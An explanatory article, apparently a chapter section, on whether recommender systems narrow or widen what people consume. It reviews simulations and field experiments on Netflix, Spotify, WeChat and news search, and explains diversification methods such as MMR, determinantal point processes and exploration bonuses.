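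These figures probably exaggerate what a real app would do, because in the main simulations everyone follows a recommendation on every trip. When Weng and colleagues lowered the adoption rate in Boston to between 25% and 75%, fewer venues went unvisited, although the recommenders' ranking on segregation stayed the same. An unvisited venue is one that has lost its visitors among the few thousand simulated residents. Tens or hundreds of thousands of other people in the location data visit as before, so the venue has not necessarily closed.

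### How creators respond

These simulations all leave out how people who make songs and videos react to what the system recommends. Chaney and colleagues note that Netflix and Amazon already use data on customers' behaviour to decide what to produce. If creators imitate whatever the system promotes, the catalogue itself may become more uniform, and re-ranking can't add variety that the catalogue lacks.

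On social platforms, viewers are often creators too. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, reports a January 2021 experiment on a large video-sharing platform that tested how the popularity of recommended creators affects viewers who also create. The platform picked a random 15% of its most popular creators, who made up less than 0.05% of all creators. For eight days it withheld their videos from the recommendations of a randomly chosen tenth of its users. Another tenth was the control group. The researchers analysed a sample of 100,000 people who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month.

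The typical creator recommended to the treated users had about 26% fewer followers. These users spent 1.34% less time watching videos but uploaded 2.71% more of their own. Their videos each got about as many likes, comments and shares over the next two years as the control group's, so the extra videos do not seem to have been worse. That comparison is less reliable than the others because the treatment also affected which users uploaded videos.

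Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra uploads. People who watch less have more time to film, and people who see lesser-known creators may feel that they could find an audience too. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a recommender that favours stars may hold viewers' attention while reducing the supply of new videos. A platform whose tests measure only watch time would miss that reduction. In the researchers' model of how users divide their time, the platform often benefits from recommending somewhat less popular creators to some groups of users.

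The experiment measured how many videos people uploaded, but not whether those videos became more varied. It also covered only how creators react to what they watch. Creators who lose recommendations may give up or copy more successful rivals, but the experiment's eight days were too short to show whether they do.

### What a simulation can establish

In a simulation, researchers can run the same population twice, with and without retraining the recommender, for as many simulated years as they like. An ordinary A/B test on a live platform can't do this, because its two groups influence each other.

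Winecoff and colleagues distinguish between using simulation to show that a cause is sufficient to produce an effect and using it to make forecasts, which requires a more realistic model. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay to predict the effects of a proposed dam, adjusting its pumps to match measurements of the real currents. The model indicated that the dam would not improve the water supply and would cause ecological damage. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods was much less realistic, but it showed that a single preference about one's neighbours is enough to segregate a town.

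Fleder and Hosanagar, Chaney and colleagues, and Anwar and colleagues built models like Schelling's. They show that a recommender can concentrate attention or make people more alike even if nobody's tastes change, but their results are little help in estimating the size of the effect on Spotify or Amazon. The models by Barlacchi and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues are closer to the model of the bay because they use real purchases, plays and journeys. But they had to assume the most important part, which is how people respond to recommendations. Individual Gini rose even at 0% adoption, which shows how easily the effect of an assumption about choice can be mistaken for an effect of the algorithm.

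Results from different simulations are also hard to combine. Lucherini and colleagues reviewed 15 simulation studies of recommenders and other online systems and found that 12 used custom-built software and few used the same measures. Winecoff and colleagues add that studies which seem to disagree about filter bubbles often measure different things. Some track whether one person's choices narrow over time, and others measure the overlap between people's choices. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* measured both and found that the two moved in opposite directions.

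Real platforms don't always behave as the models suggest. According to Weng and colleagues, a randomised experiment on Spotify found less variety for each listener and more variety overall, which is the opposite of the diversity paradox.

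## Do recommenders in use narrow or widen what people consume?

Whether a recommender narrows or widens what people consume depends partly on what they would have seen without it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara each watch three films. Without a recommender, they choose nine different films, which gives an HHI of 0.11. With one, all three watch the same hit, and each adds two films that nobody else watches, so the HHI is 0.19. If the service instead shows everyone its three most popular films and they watch those, the HHI is 0.33. Viewing is therefore more concentrated with the recommender than with no recommendations, but less concentrated than with a popularity list.

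Two early field experiments, one with each of these baselines, found opposite effects on concentration.

### Shoppers and podcast listeners

In August 2013, a large North American retailer spent two weeks testing recommendations on its Canadian website. On each product's page, a random tenth of visitors saw items that others had viewed along with that product. Another tenth saw items that others had bought along with it, and the rest saw no recommendations. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) analysed the views and purchases of 1,138,238 users.

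Both recommenders concentrated sales, and the purchase-based one had the larger effect. It raised the share of purchases going to the best-selling subcategory (a group such as speakers or desktop computers) from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the share going to the top five from 10.0% to 14.5%. Individual shoppers' purchases didn't clearly become more or less varied, but most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks, so the experiment could easily have missed a change.

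Purchase-based recommendations led shoppers to explore more. Buyers of the best-selling subcategory also bought from 61 others, compared with 43 in the control group. But similar shoppers branched out to the same kinds of products, which added to the sales of best sellers. Purchases per buyer rose by 5% with purchase-based recommendations. Niche products lost market share, but even the least popular subcategories sold more than they did without recommendations.

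Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, reported a different pattern in a two-week experiment on Spotify in 2019. It covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. The app's home page offered each of them ten podcasts. For a randomly chosen group, a neural network picked the ten using each person's music history and demographic details. Everyone else saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own age group, gender and country.

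In an experiment by Holtz and colleagues, personalised recommendations raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the average entropy of a listener's categories was 11.51% lower than in the control group. Listeners also differed more from one another, as a measure of how far their category mixes lay from the group's average mix rose by 5.96%. Attention was also less concentrated across the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts, where the Gini coefficient fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

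The fall in individual diversity is based on very short listening histories. Only 4.8% of the control group and 6.5% of the treatment group streamed any podcast, and those who did averaged about 1.6 and 1.5 streams, respectively. With so few streams, entropy depends heavily on how creators label their podcasts, because the researchers split each stream evenly among a podcast's categories. A person who plays only one podcast has an entropy of 2 bits if it has four category tags and 0 if it has one. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall came from podcasts with fewer tags.

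The two groups of listeners also differed because the personalised list attracted many people who would otherwise have streamed nothing. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on those who would have listened in either case, and found almost the same fall, 11.29%. Average entropy across all users, counting those who never listened as 0, rose by 21.16%. Personalisation brought more people to podcasts but narrowed the range of categories each listener chose.

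These effects faded quickly after the experiment. Spotify had removed the list by then, so we can learn little from this about people who get personalised recommendations for years.

### Replacing Netflix's recommender

Most people who use a streaming service already get personalised recommendations, so a practical question is what would happen if the service used a different recommender. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, simulated three replacements for Netflix's recommender. They first modelled demand from the viewing of about 2 million US users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles, over 35 days in early 2025.

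In the model, a user watches one title a day or nothing. A title's appeal, v, is the sum of two parts. The first is its match with the user's taste, which the model infers from what the user has already watched. The second is a bonus if Netflix recommends the title, and its size depends on the title and its position on the home page. The probability that the user watches title j is

P(j) = exp(v(j)) ÷ (1 + sum of exp(v) over all titles)

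The 1 in the divisor represents watching nothing. Suppose Netflix had only two films, each with an appeal of −1. A user would watch each with a probability of 21% and watch nothing with a probability of 58%. Recommending the first film, with a bonus of 1, would raise its probability to 42% and lower the other film's to 16% and that of watching nothing to 42%. About a quarter of the first film's gain would come from the other film, and the rest from days when the user would have watched nothing.

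The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles that people would probably like anyway. The researchers therefore compared users with similar histories who got different recommendations. They attribute these differences in recommendations to exploration, the random variation that Netflix adds to learn what people like.

A randomised experiment then tested the model. Netflix took eight groups of about 1 million users and, for five weeks, showed each group more titles of one kind, such as series or unscripted shows, and fewer of the others. The researchers measured which other titles users watched instead when a title appeared less often, and whether they watched nothing at all. The correlation between these shifts in viewing and the model's predictions was 0.86.

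The table shows the simulated results of replacing the 2025 recommender. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Matrix factorisation, a method Netflix used around 2015, predicts tastes from patterns in who watched what.

| Simulated replacement | Engagement | HHI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
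| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

A 42.5% increase in the HHI is equivalent to a 30% drop in the number of titles watched, if all were watched equally often. Yet the Gini coefficient barely changes. Suppose a service has 1,000 titles, of which ten get 5% of viewing each and the others share the remaining half equally. If one of the ten rises to 14% and the other nine fall to 4%, the HHI increases by 36% but the Gini coefficient by only 0.2%. The HHI depends mostly on the biggest hits because it squares the shares, while the Gini coefficient mainly reflects the gap between the ten hits and the 990 other titles. A researcher who used only the Gini coefficient would conclude that a popularity list left the diversity of viewing unchanged.

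Surprisingly, the random list in this table spreads viewing only slightly more than the 2025 recommender does, perhaps because people ignore most random suggestions and search for well-known titles instead.

Every figure in the table comes from the model. The randomised experiment supports its predictions for modest changes, about the size of those Netflix routinely tests, but replacing the whole recommender would be a much larger change. Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses of engagement would probably be larger than the model predicts, because viewers might also stop trusting a worse recommender. Their matrix factorisation was basic and untuned, which may exaggerate how much Netflix has improved since 2015. Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

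The study also estimates how much each of three causes contributes to people being more likely to watch a title recommended to them than an average user who doesn't get the recommendation. About 51% of the difference arises because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch the title. Another 42% arises because those people respond more strongly to the recommendation, and only 7% is the effect that recommending the title to anyone would have. Their response was strongest for moderately popular titles. The biggest hits appeal to almost everyone, so choosing the right audience matters less, and the least popular titles may be too obscure for Netflix to find the right audience.

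*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports the Netflix experiment with 8.5 million users, which supports this picture with evidence from real viewers. The experiment compared people who got the company's improvements to its algorithms during 2025 with a control group that kept the earlier version, and found that the improvements shifted viewing from superstar titles to moderately popular ones. Neither study measured whether individual viewers watched a wider range of titles.

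### Articles from an algorithm or from friends

On social media, the alternative to an algorithm's recommendations is often whatever friends share. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, compared the two in a two-week experiment on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app. They randomly divided 2,141,267 users of its article feed into three groups. One group got articles chosen by an algorithm. The other two got articles that their friends had shared, but only one of these groups could see the friends' endorsements.

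The researchers counted an article as novel if its topic, one of 60, did not appear among the articles the user had clicked in the previous month. Articles in the feed were 1.31% more likely to be novel when the feed showed friends' articles without endorsements than when the algorithm chose them. But the articles that people clicked were 2.82% more likely to be novel when the algorithm had chosen them.

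These results fit together because people mostly prefer familiar topics. Across the experiment, the odds that a user clicked a novel article were about half the odds for a familiar one. The algorithm narrowed this gap, apparently by finding novel articles that suited the reader. Suppose friends share 40 novel articles and a reader clicks four of them, along with eight familiar ones, so a third of the clicks are novel. If an algorithm offers only 38 novel articles but the reader clicks five of them, again with eight familiar ones, the novel share of clicks rises to 38%.

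Visible endorsements also made people's clicks 0.68% more novel. All these differences are small, but the true gap between algorithmic and friend-based recommendations is probably larger than measured, because WeChat used the algorithm to fill the feed whenever friends' articles ran out.

Novelty in this experiment is also a limited measure of variety. Users had clicked only 12.5 articles on average in the previous month, so a "new" topic may be one they regularly follow elsewhere. Huang and colleagues measured the average novelty of each click, which doesn't show whether different users read more of the same articles or whether attention spread over more of the articles available on WeChat.

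### AI answers in a newspaper's search

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, measured both variety and overlap in an experiment on 37,561 readers who used *The Washington Post*'s search between 1 October and 7 November 2024. The control group saw an ordinary ranked list of articles. The treatment group saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that summarised and cited up to five articles from the newspaper's archive. This kind of AI answer selects a few articles from a large collection, as a recommender does, though it is not a conventional recommender.

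The researchers sorted articles into 58 topics and calculated the effective number of topics, which is the number of equally common topics that would have the same entropy. They counted consumption both with and without the AI answers.

| | Control group | AI group, opened articles only | AI group, articles and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics for one reader | 4.58 | 4.61 | 5.55 |
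| Effective number of topics for all readers together | 44.4 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| Share of all consumption on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| Readers who met at least one widely read topic | 36.9% | 35.1% | 55.4% |

With the answers included, individual readers covered more topics, the audience's attention spread more widely, and more readers came across the topics that many others were reading about. With only opened articles counted, the range of topics per reader was practically unchanged and slightly fewer readers came across a widely read topic, but the audience's attention still spread a little more widely.

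The larger gains depend on counting an AI answer as equivalent to an article. An answer counted as soon as it appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it. Its topics were the average of those in the articles it cited, so one answer could add several topics at once. Answers made up about 42% of the treatment group's measured consumption but only about 6% of the words in the articles and answers combined. Halving the weight of answers reduced the gain in topics per reader from 0.97 to 0.61.

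The increase in overlap also needs care, because it partly reflects how many readers had any measured consumption. Lee and colleagues compared every pair of readers and scored similarity as 0 when either reader had none. Average similarity was 0.026 in the control group and 0.068 in the treatment group. But about 89% of the treatment group had some measured consumption, compared with 60% of the control group, because merely seeing an answer counted as consumption. Among pairs in which both readers had some, average similarity works out to about 0.070 in the control group and 0.086 in the treatment group, a rise of about 22%, whereas the published average more than doubles.

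When people consume more, their consumption can become both broader and more alike, which is one of the combinations that Anwar and colleagues' distinction allows. Consumption of the 14 most widely read topics increased by 69%, and that of all other topics by 95%. Readers had more in common in absolute terms, although the widely read topics made up a smaller share of what they consumed, 46% compared with 50%.

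The newspaper did not disclose exactly how it assigned readers to groups. The share assigned to the AI group varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly before the first search. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results.

### When a language model recommends

People can also ask a chatbot what to buy or watch, or let a software agent choose for them. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's own choices with those of agents built on large language models. Participants could choose from 150 options, for example on a film platform. A generic agent had no information about the participant, while a personalised agent received a 20-line summary of the participant's ChatGPT history. The study concludes that using such agents makes people's choices less distinctive (that is, more popular) and less diverse.

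The same study tested a weaker form of influence, in which ChatGPT only sorted the options and people chose for themselves. Sorting had little effect. The only significant result was a small difference in distinctiveness between people who saw a personalised order and people who saw a random one. If this holds outside the experiment, delegating a choice to a language model could homogenise consumption more than taking its advice does.

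Studies of whether language models favour a few brands also need a baseline, because a chatbot that mostly recommends the largest carmakers may only be reflecting how many cars they sell. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a study of five industries, originally used a Gini coefficient of 0.60 as its dividing line. Ten brands reach this value if one gets 70% of the recommendations and the others share the rest equally. The study now also compares each brand's rank in the recommendations with its rank by size, and concentration in the recommendations with concentration in the industry. Its Gini coefficients cover only ten selected brands per industry, so they can't exceed 0.90 and are not comparable with one for Netflix's 7,000 titles.

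Brands in language models' recommendations are difficult to count. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, entropy and the top brand's share of mentions. It finds brands by searching the models' answers for names in a dictionary. In a check of 50 answers about gifts, the dictionary found at most 43% of the brands that a second automated search found, missing mainly games, toys and platforms. Nine of its 52 matches were ordinary words such as "beats" and "block". Concentration figures from this method therefore describe only the brands in the dictionary. Concentrated answers also needn't lead to equally concentrated purchases.

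### Why the findings differ

The table lists what each study compared and found. A dash means the study did not report that measure. All the studies are randomised experiments except the Netflix simulation.

| Study | Recommender | Compared with | One person's variety | Spread of attention | Overlap between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar | Two collaborative filters | No recommendations | No clear change | Narrower | – |
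| Holtz and colleagues | Personalised podcasts | Podcasts popular in the user's demographic group | Narrower | Wider | Lower |
| Zielnicki and colleagues (simulated) | Netflix's 2025 system | Popularity list or matrix factorisation | – | Wider | – |
| *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* | Netflix's system with 2025 improvements | The earlier version | – | Wider | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Algorithmic feed | Articles from friends | More novel clicks | – | – |
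| Lee and colleagues | AI answers above search results | Search results alone | Wider if answers count | Wider | Higher |

Studies disagree about concentration largely because they used different baselines. Personalised recommenders spread attention when researchers compared them with popularity lists or less accurate recommenders, and concentrated it when the alternative was no recommendations. But the retailer's experiment, which made the comparison with no recommendations, was also the oldest and used simple collaborative filters, so the algorithm may partly explain its result. Spotify's model started from people's music histories and could suggest a podcast that few people had heard. Testing a current recommender against no recommendations would separate the two explanations.

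Results also vary between domains, even within one experiment. Lee and Hosanagar found the diversity paradox at a real retailer: individual customers bought a wider range of films, while film sales overall became more concentrated. For the retailer's other products, changes in individual variety were mostly too small to detect and varied in direction. In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, following more recommendations spread each person's Last.fm listening much more evenly across artists, but only mildly affected how evenly each person's Amazon purchases were spread.

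Two studies of music streaming seem to conflict mainly because they measure variety differently. In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) examined a year of listening by 8,639 subscribers to Deezer, a French service. They divided the number of different songs each person played by that person's total number of plays. This ratio averaged 0.39 for people who relied mostly on algorithmic recommendations and 0.28 for people who chose nearly all their music themselves. Anderson and colleagues found the music Spotify users chose for themselves was more diverse than what algorithms chose. Someone who plays 100 similar folk songs once each would get the highest possible score on the Deezer measure but count as a specialist on the GS-score used in the Spotify study.

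Neither music study was randomised, and people who let an algorithm choose may simply want more or less variety than people who don't. Villermet and colleagues argue that the effect depends on the type of listener, and they prefer the term "filter niches" to "filter bubbles".

Their data also show how much the choice of baseline matters outside experiments. The 73 most popular artists accounted for a quarter of all plays in the Deezer sample, but only 17% of plays among listeners who relied mostly on algorithms. Playlists compiled by Deezer's editors leaned towards popular artists. The same artists accounted for 41% of the songs on the French commercial radio station NRJ and 2% on the public station FIP. Switching to algorithmic playlists would therefore probably give an NRJ listener fewer hits and a FIP listener more.

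## How can recommendations be made more diverse?

A platform can limit repetition with simple rules, such as a cap on consecutive posts by one author. LinkedIn has used such rules in its feed. When its engineers switched them all off as a test, the number of daily users fell by 0.18%, according to *From Features to Transformers* (2025). The engineers still considered the rules crude because the same template applied to every member.

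Most other methods re-rank recommendations, usually giving up some predicted relevance for variety. Many re-rank each user's list separately, which limits how much they can reduce similarity between users' lists or the concentration of recommendations on a few popular items.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) began as a way to order search results. In *Summarization* (1998), Goldstein and Carbonell imagine a reporter researching airline disasters who finds that the top 30 or so results all describe the same crash. All of these results are relevant, but those after the first few add little new information.

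MMR fills a list one place at a time. For each place, it calculates a score for every remaining item and picks the highest:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already on the list

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the method ranks by relevance alone.

Suppose a recommender gives two thrillers relevance scores of 0.90 and 0.88, a comedy 0.70 and a documentary 0.60. The two thrillers have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0. Ranking by relevance would put both thrillers at the top.

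With λ at 0.7, the better thriller still comes first, because there is nothing on the list yet for it to repeat. For second place, the other thriller scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.346 and the comedy scores 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49, so the comedy comes second, the documentary third and the other thriller last. With λ at 0.95, the other thriller scores 0.791 and the comedy 0.665, so the other thriller stays second. The comedy moves ahead of it when λ falls below about 0.83.

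Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) takes little computation and reduces repetition within a list. But it penalises each candidate only for its similarity to the closest match already in the list, so a tenth thriller is penalised no more than an equally similar second one. Once every genre has appeared, the remaining recommendations can again come mostly from the user's favourite genre.

Goldstein and Carbonell wanted users to choose λ, starting at about 0.3 to survey a subject and moving to about 0.7 to focus on part of it. In a pilot with five undergraduates, four chose MMR for their final search. The fifth preferred the ordinary ranking because it grouped similar stories.

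### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) scores a whole set of items at once. Picture each item as an arrow whose length is its relevance. Similar items point in similar directions. Two arrows form the sides of a parallelogram, which has a large area if both arrows are long and they point in different directions. The score of a pair is the square of this area, and the score of a larger set is the square of the corresponding volume. A standard calculation called a determinant gives the result. For two items with relevance q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, it is

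score = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Together, the two thrillers score 0.90² × 0.88² × (1 − 0.81) = 0.119. The better thriller and the comedy score 0.90² × 0.70² = 0.397. A system can pick the set with the highest score, or draw a set at random, with each set's probability proportional to its score.

| Pair | Score | Chance in a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Better thriller and comedy | 0.397 | 24% |
| Other thriller and comedy | 0.379 | 23% |
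| Better thriller and documentary | 0.292 | 18% |
| Other thriller and documentary | 0.279 | 17% |
| Comedy and documentary | 0.176 | 11% |
| Both thrillers | 0.119 | 7% |

Unlike MMR, a DPP accounts for every similarity in the set. The second thriller adds 19% of what it would add if it were unlike the first. A third thriller, with a similarity of 0.9 to both, would add 15%.

A large platform can't use a DPP to score every possible list, because there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose ten videos from 500. YouTube's home page system instead built each list greedily, at each step adding whichever video raised the determinant most. *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm et al., 2018) reported substantial short-term and long-term increases in engagement.

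Greedy selection always produces the same list from the same scores. In *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) used a determinantal point process (DPP) to draw lists at random instead, so that refreshing the page brought new suggestions. They worked on the pass Culture, a French government app that gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on culture. Users spent much of it on books and cinema, and the programme aimed to broaden their habits. The DPP selected 60 items from the 1,000 retrieved for each user. A ten-day randomised test covered about 400,000 users.

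| Version | Click rate | Novelty score (maximum 6.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No DPP | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| DPP using relevance and similarity | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| DPP using similarity only | 0.29% | 3.59 |

Recommendations earned novelty points when their category, venue or genre was new to the user. With relevance included, the DPP raised the novelty score by 12% but cut the click rate by 37%. Clicks may have fallen partly because relevance had too little weight. In an offline test, the average match between users and recommendations fell by 24% when the DPP used relevance scores and by 27% without them. Ibrahim and colleagues plan to give relevance more weight. The novelty score measures only what the app recommended, so it doesn't show whether more teenagers went to the theatre.

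Pinterest, where people save images called Pins to themed boards, had better results. In a 2026 post on the company's engineering blog, He, He and colleagues report that Pinterest introduced a DPP in 2021, and that removing it reduced time spent by more than 2% after the first week. When the engineers removed diversification from the feed, people saved more Pins on the first day but fewer by the second week, so a one-day test would have made the less varied feed look better.

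In early 2025 Pinterest switched to sliding spectrum decomposition, a method that Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Sliding Spectrum Decomposition for Diversified Recommendation*. The method uses the similarities between Pins in a window that moves down the feed as it is filled to identify their main themes, then lowers the scores of candidate Pins from themes that have already appeared often. Because this is faster to compute than a DPP, the engineers could compare Pins by their images and text as well as by the boards people save them to.

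### Calibrated re-ranking

MMR and DPPs penalise similarity whatever the user's history. Calibrated re-ranking, which Steck proposed along with the measure of calibration, instead aims for a list whose mix of genres matches what the user has chosen before. It gives a list the value

(1 − w) × total relevance − w × divergence from the user's history

and adds one item at a time, choosing whichever gives the longer list the highest value.

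Suppose Clara's history is 60% thrillers, 20% comedies and 20% documentaries, and the better thriller is already on her list. Adding the other thriller gives a divergence of 2.2 bits, while adding the comedy gives 1.2. With w at 0.5, the two-thriller list scores −0.22 and the list with the comedy scores 0.19, so the comedy takes second place. For someone who has only watched thrillers, two thrillers score 0.89 and the thriller and comedy score 0.31, so the second thriller stays.

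Calibration matches the mix of categories in a person's recommendations to the mix in their history, so it protects their lesser interests but can't introduce new ones. It also needs reliable category labels. An editor can choose a different target mix, as Heitz and colleagues did when they re-ranked news towards a set mix of political parties and of positive and negative articles.

### Diversifying by intent

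Someone who opens YouTube to catch up on a favourite channel may want less variety than someone with an hour to fill. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2025) describes a re-ranking method for YouTube's home page that estimates whether the user wants something familiar or a video from a channel they have not watched before.

A model uses a person's past viewing, the current session, and the time and day to estimate how likely they are to explore, that is, to watch a new channel. Engineers trained it on whether people went on to watch a new or a familiar channel, and retrained it every six hours. Given a page where a user explored and one where a user didn't, it would assign the first a higher probability about 73% of the time. People were more likely to explore later in a long session, and less likely if they usually watched videos to the end. Their predicted probability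 of exploring varied over the day but was fairly stable from day to day.

The method then fills the page from the top. For each place, it picks the video with the highest value of

quality score × (probability of satisfying the user)^γ

The quality score comes from the earlier ranking stages, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. After placing a video, the method updates its estimate of what the user wants as if the user hadn't wanted that video.

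Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ana wants something new, and if she does, the top video, from a new channel, has a 50% chance of satisfying her. Its overall chance of satisfying her is 30%. If it fails, the probability that she wants something new falls, by Bayes' theorem, to 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 43%. The probability that she wants something familiar rises to 57%, which favors familiar channels for second place.

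That advantage is slight because YouTube set γ to 0.02, so it mostly decides between videos with nearly equal scores. If a familiar video and a new one would each satisfy Ana half the time when she is in the right mood, the familiar one gets the second spot only if its quality score is less than about 0.6% below the new one's.

In a randomised test, the method raised the number of daily users by 0.05%, which would be half a million people on a service with a billion daily users. It also raised "overall user enjoyment", a measure that combined time spent, survey answers and checks on content quality, by 0.09%. Both gains were statistically significant, and they were improvements on a system that already used a method similar to YouTube's DPP.

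Users also watched more from new channels, returned to those channels more often and watched videos on more topics, and these gains grew during the test. Better timing seems to explain part of the improvement. On pages where the predicted appetite for novelty was higher than on about 80% of all pages, the method showed about as many new channels as before, but people watched 4% more from them.

Increasing γ from 0.005 to 0.04 steadily raised the variety of topics people watched and lowered the predicted relevance of the recommendations. The gain in daily users peaked when γ was around 0.02.

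The method also worked with other intents. When it estimated which creators a person wanted to watch, daily users rose by 0.05% and viewing of new creators by 0.56%. When it estimated whether a person wanted a long or a short video, enjoyment rose by 0.06% and viewing from the home page by 0.59%. Wang and colleagues did not report how long the tests ran, and their measures don't show whether users became more or less alike.

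### When varied lists are all the same

Suppose the service with nine films, three in each genre, recommends the same three thrillers to Ana, Ben and Clara. MMR replaces two of the thrillers on each list with the highest-scoring comedy and documentary, which raises intra-list diversity from 0 to 1. But if the same comedy and documentary score highest for all three users, the lists remain identical, coverage stays at 3/9 and the Gini coefficient stays at 0.67. MMR doesn't prevent this because it compares items only within each user's list.

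Re-ranking to make each user's recommendations more varied can also make different users' recommendations more alike. This could easily happen when a system has little data on a user's taste in a genre, such as comedy, and recommends what everyone else likes.

Heitz and colleagues' tests on Danish news data show the gap between these kinds of diversity. The first three rows of the table show results for the same neural recommender, with and without re-ranking. Fragmentation is lower when readers get more news stories in common with each other.

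| Method | Variety of parties within a list | Fragmentation between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Neural recommender alone | 0.343 | 0.610 |
| With re-ranking towards a target mix | 0.789 | 0.612 |
| With MMR | 0.807 | 0.613 |
| Filter that gives all readers articles on shared key issues | 0.556 | 0.418 |
| Random walk with a target mix | 0.789 | 0.394 |

Both re-ranking methods more than doubled the variety of parties in each list and left fragmentation almost unchanged. The random walk, which follows links between readers and articles, matched the target mix just as well and had much lower fragmentation. Its accuracy was 0.554, compared with 0.564 for the neural recommender and 0.5 for guessing. On data from MSN News, adding MMR to the same type of neural recommender raised fragmentation from 0.503 to 0.594, so MMR's effect on fragmentation is hard to predict.

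### Boosting neglected items

To spread attention over more of the catalogue, a system has to account for how much attention each item already gets. Popularity-aware re-ranking does this by blending an item's relevance with a bonus for being less popular, as Weng and colleagues did for restaurants. Suppose relevance has a weight of 0.7 and the bonus has a weight of 0.3. A popular film with a relevance of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.1 scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. An obscure film with a relevance of 0.7 and a bonus of 0.9 scores 0.76, so it ranks higher. This can raise coverage and lower the Gini coefficient, but a person's list may still contain only obscure thrillers.

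Exploration means showing items whose appeal is uncertain, to learn about them. The simplest version gives a small share of places to random items. Thompson sampling is more selective. It randomly draws a plausible success rate for each item and shows the items with the highest draws. For an item with two clicks from 40 showings, the draw might be anywhere from about 2% to 15%, while for one with 500 clicks from 10,000 showings it will be close to 5%. The newer item therefore gets some chances but loses them if people don't click, whereas a popularity bonus can keep promoting an item even after many users have ignored it.

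Another approach, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the version that Pinterest uses:

bonus = α ÷ √(1 + β × number of times shown)

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.01, a new Pin gets a bonus of 0.2. The bonus falls to 0.1 after the Pin has been shown 300 times and to 0.02 after 9,900. In search, Pinterest gives this bonus only to results that are relevant enough to the query.

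A bonus in the final ranking can't help an item that an earlier stage has discarded, so Pinterest's engineers traced how many new Pins survived each stage. At one time, the feed of related Pins lost most of them at ranking, while search lost them at retrieval. The engineers created a separate pool of promising new Pins for retrieval. They also randomly hid Pins' past engagement figures while training the ranking model, so that it relied more on the images and text.

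These corrections seem to have mattered more than the bonus. In the feed of related Pins, the separate pool raised engagement with under-explored Pins by 16.9%, and better information for the ranking model raised it by 18.5%. The simple bonus added 3.1%, and a more sophisticated estimate of uncertainty added another 5.3%. These figures are sums of results from separate launches, so the comparison is rough.

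Since 2024, the whole system has increased showings of new content by 350%. The number of successful content providers (those whose share of engagement passes a set threshold) rose by 99% between 2024 and 2025. The 99% rise is a comparison between two years, not two randomised groups, so other changes at Pinterest may have contributed to it.

With exploration, users see more items that turn out not to suit them. To measure the long-term benefit, Pinterest gives one group of users only older content and another group a pool of the same size that includes new content. Gudmundsson and colleagues found that the gain in retention outweighed the short-term harm. Smaller creators also benefited, but this doesn't show that each user's feed became more varied.

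### Methods that use language models

Recommenders can also use exploration to look for new interests in a user. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that recommenders built for this usually learn from users' past moves between topics, which keeps them in the feedback loop. A language model can suggest connections that are missing from the platform's own data. In this project, Google's Gemini proposed new topics based on two that a user had already watched, and a second model aligned the proposals with users' feedback. In a live test on a short-video platform with billions of users, the resulting recommendations were more novel and of better quality than those from existing models.

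*Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) used Gemini to interpret the videos themselves. In a test of more than 30 days, this increased novelty more than the platform's existing models, including some designed for exploration.

A more recent system uses the smaller Gemini Nano to write a description of each user that includes a list of established interests and a list of interests worth exploring. For each request, the system picks one interest at random from each list and searches for matching videos. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a significant increase in users exploring topics outside their usual range, mainly due to the list of interests worth exploring.

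In all three projects, a recommendation is novel if it differs from the user's own history. If a language model suggests the same new topic to everyone who likes cooking and travel, each person may view a wider range of topics while their viewing becomes more like that of the others.

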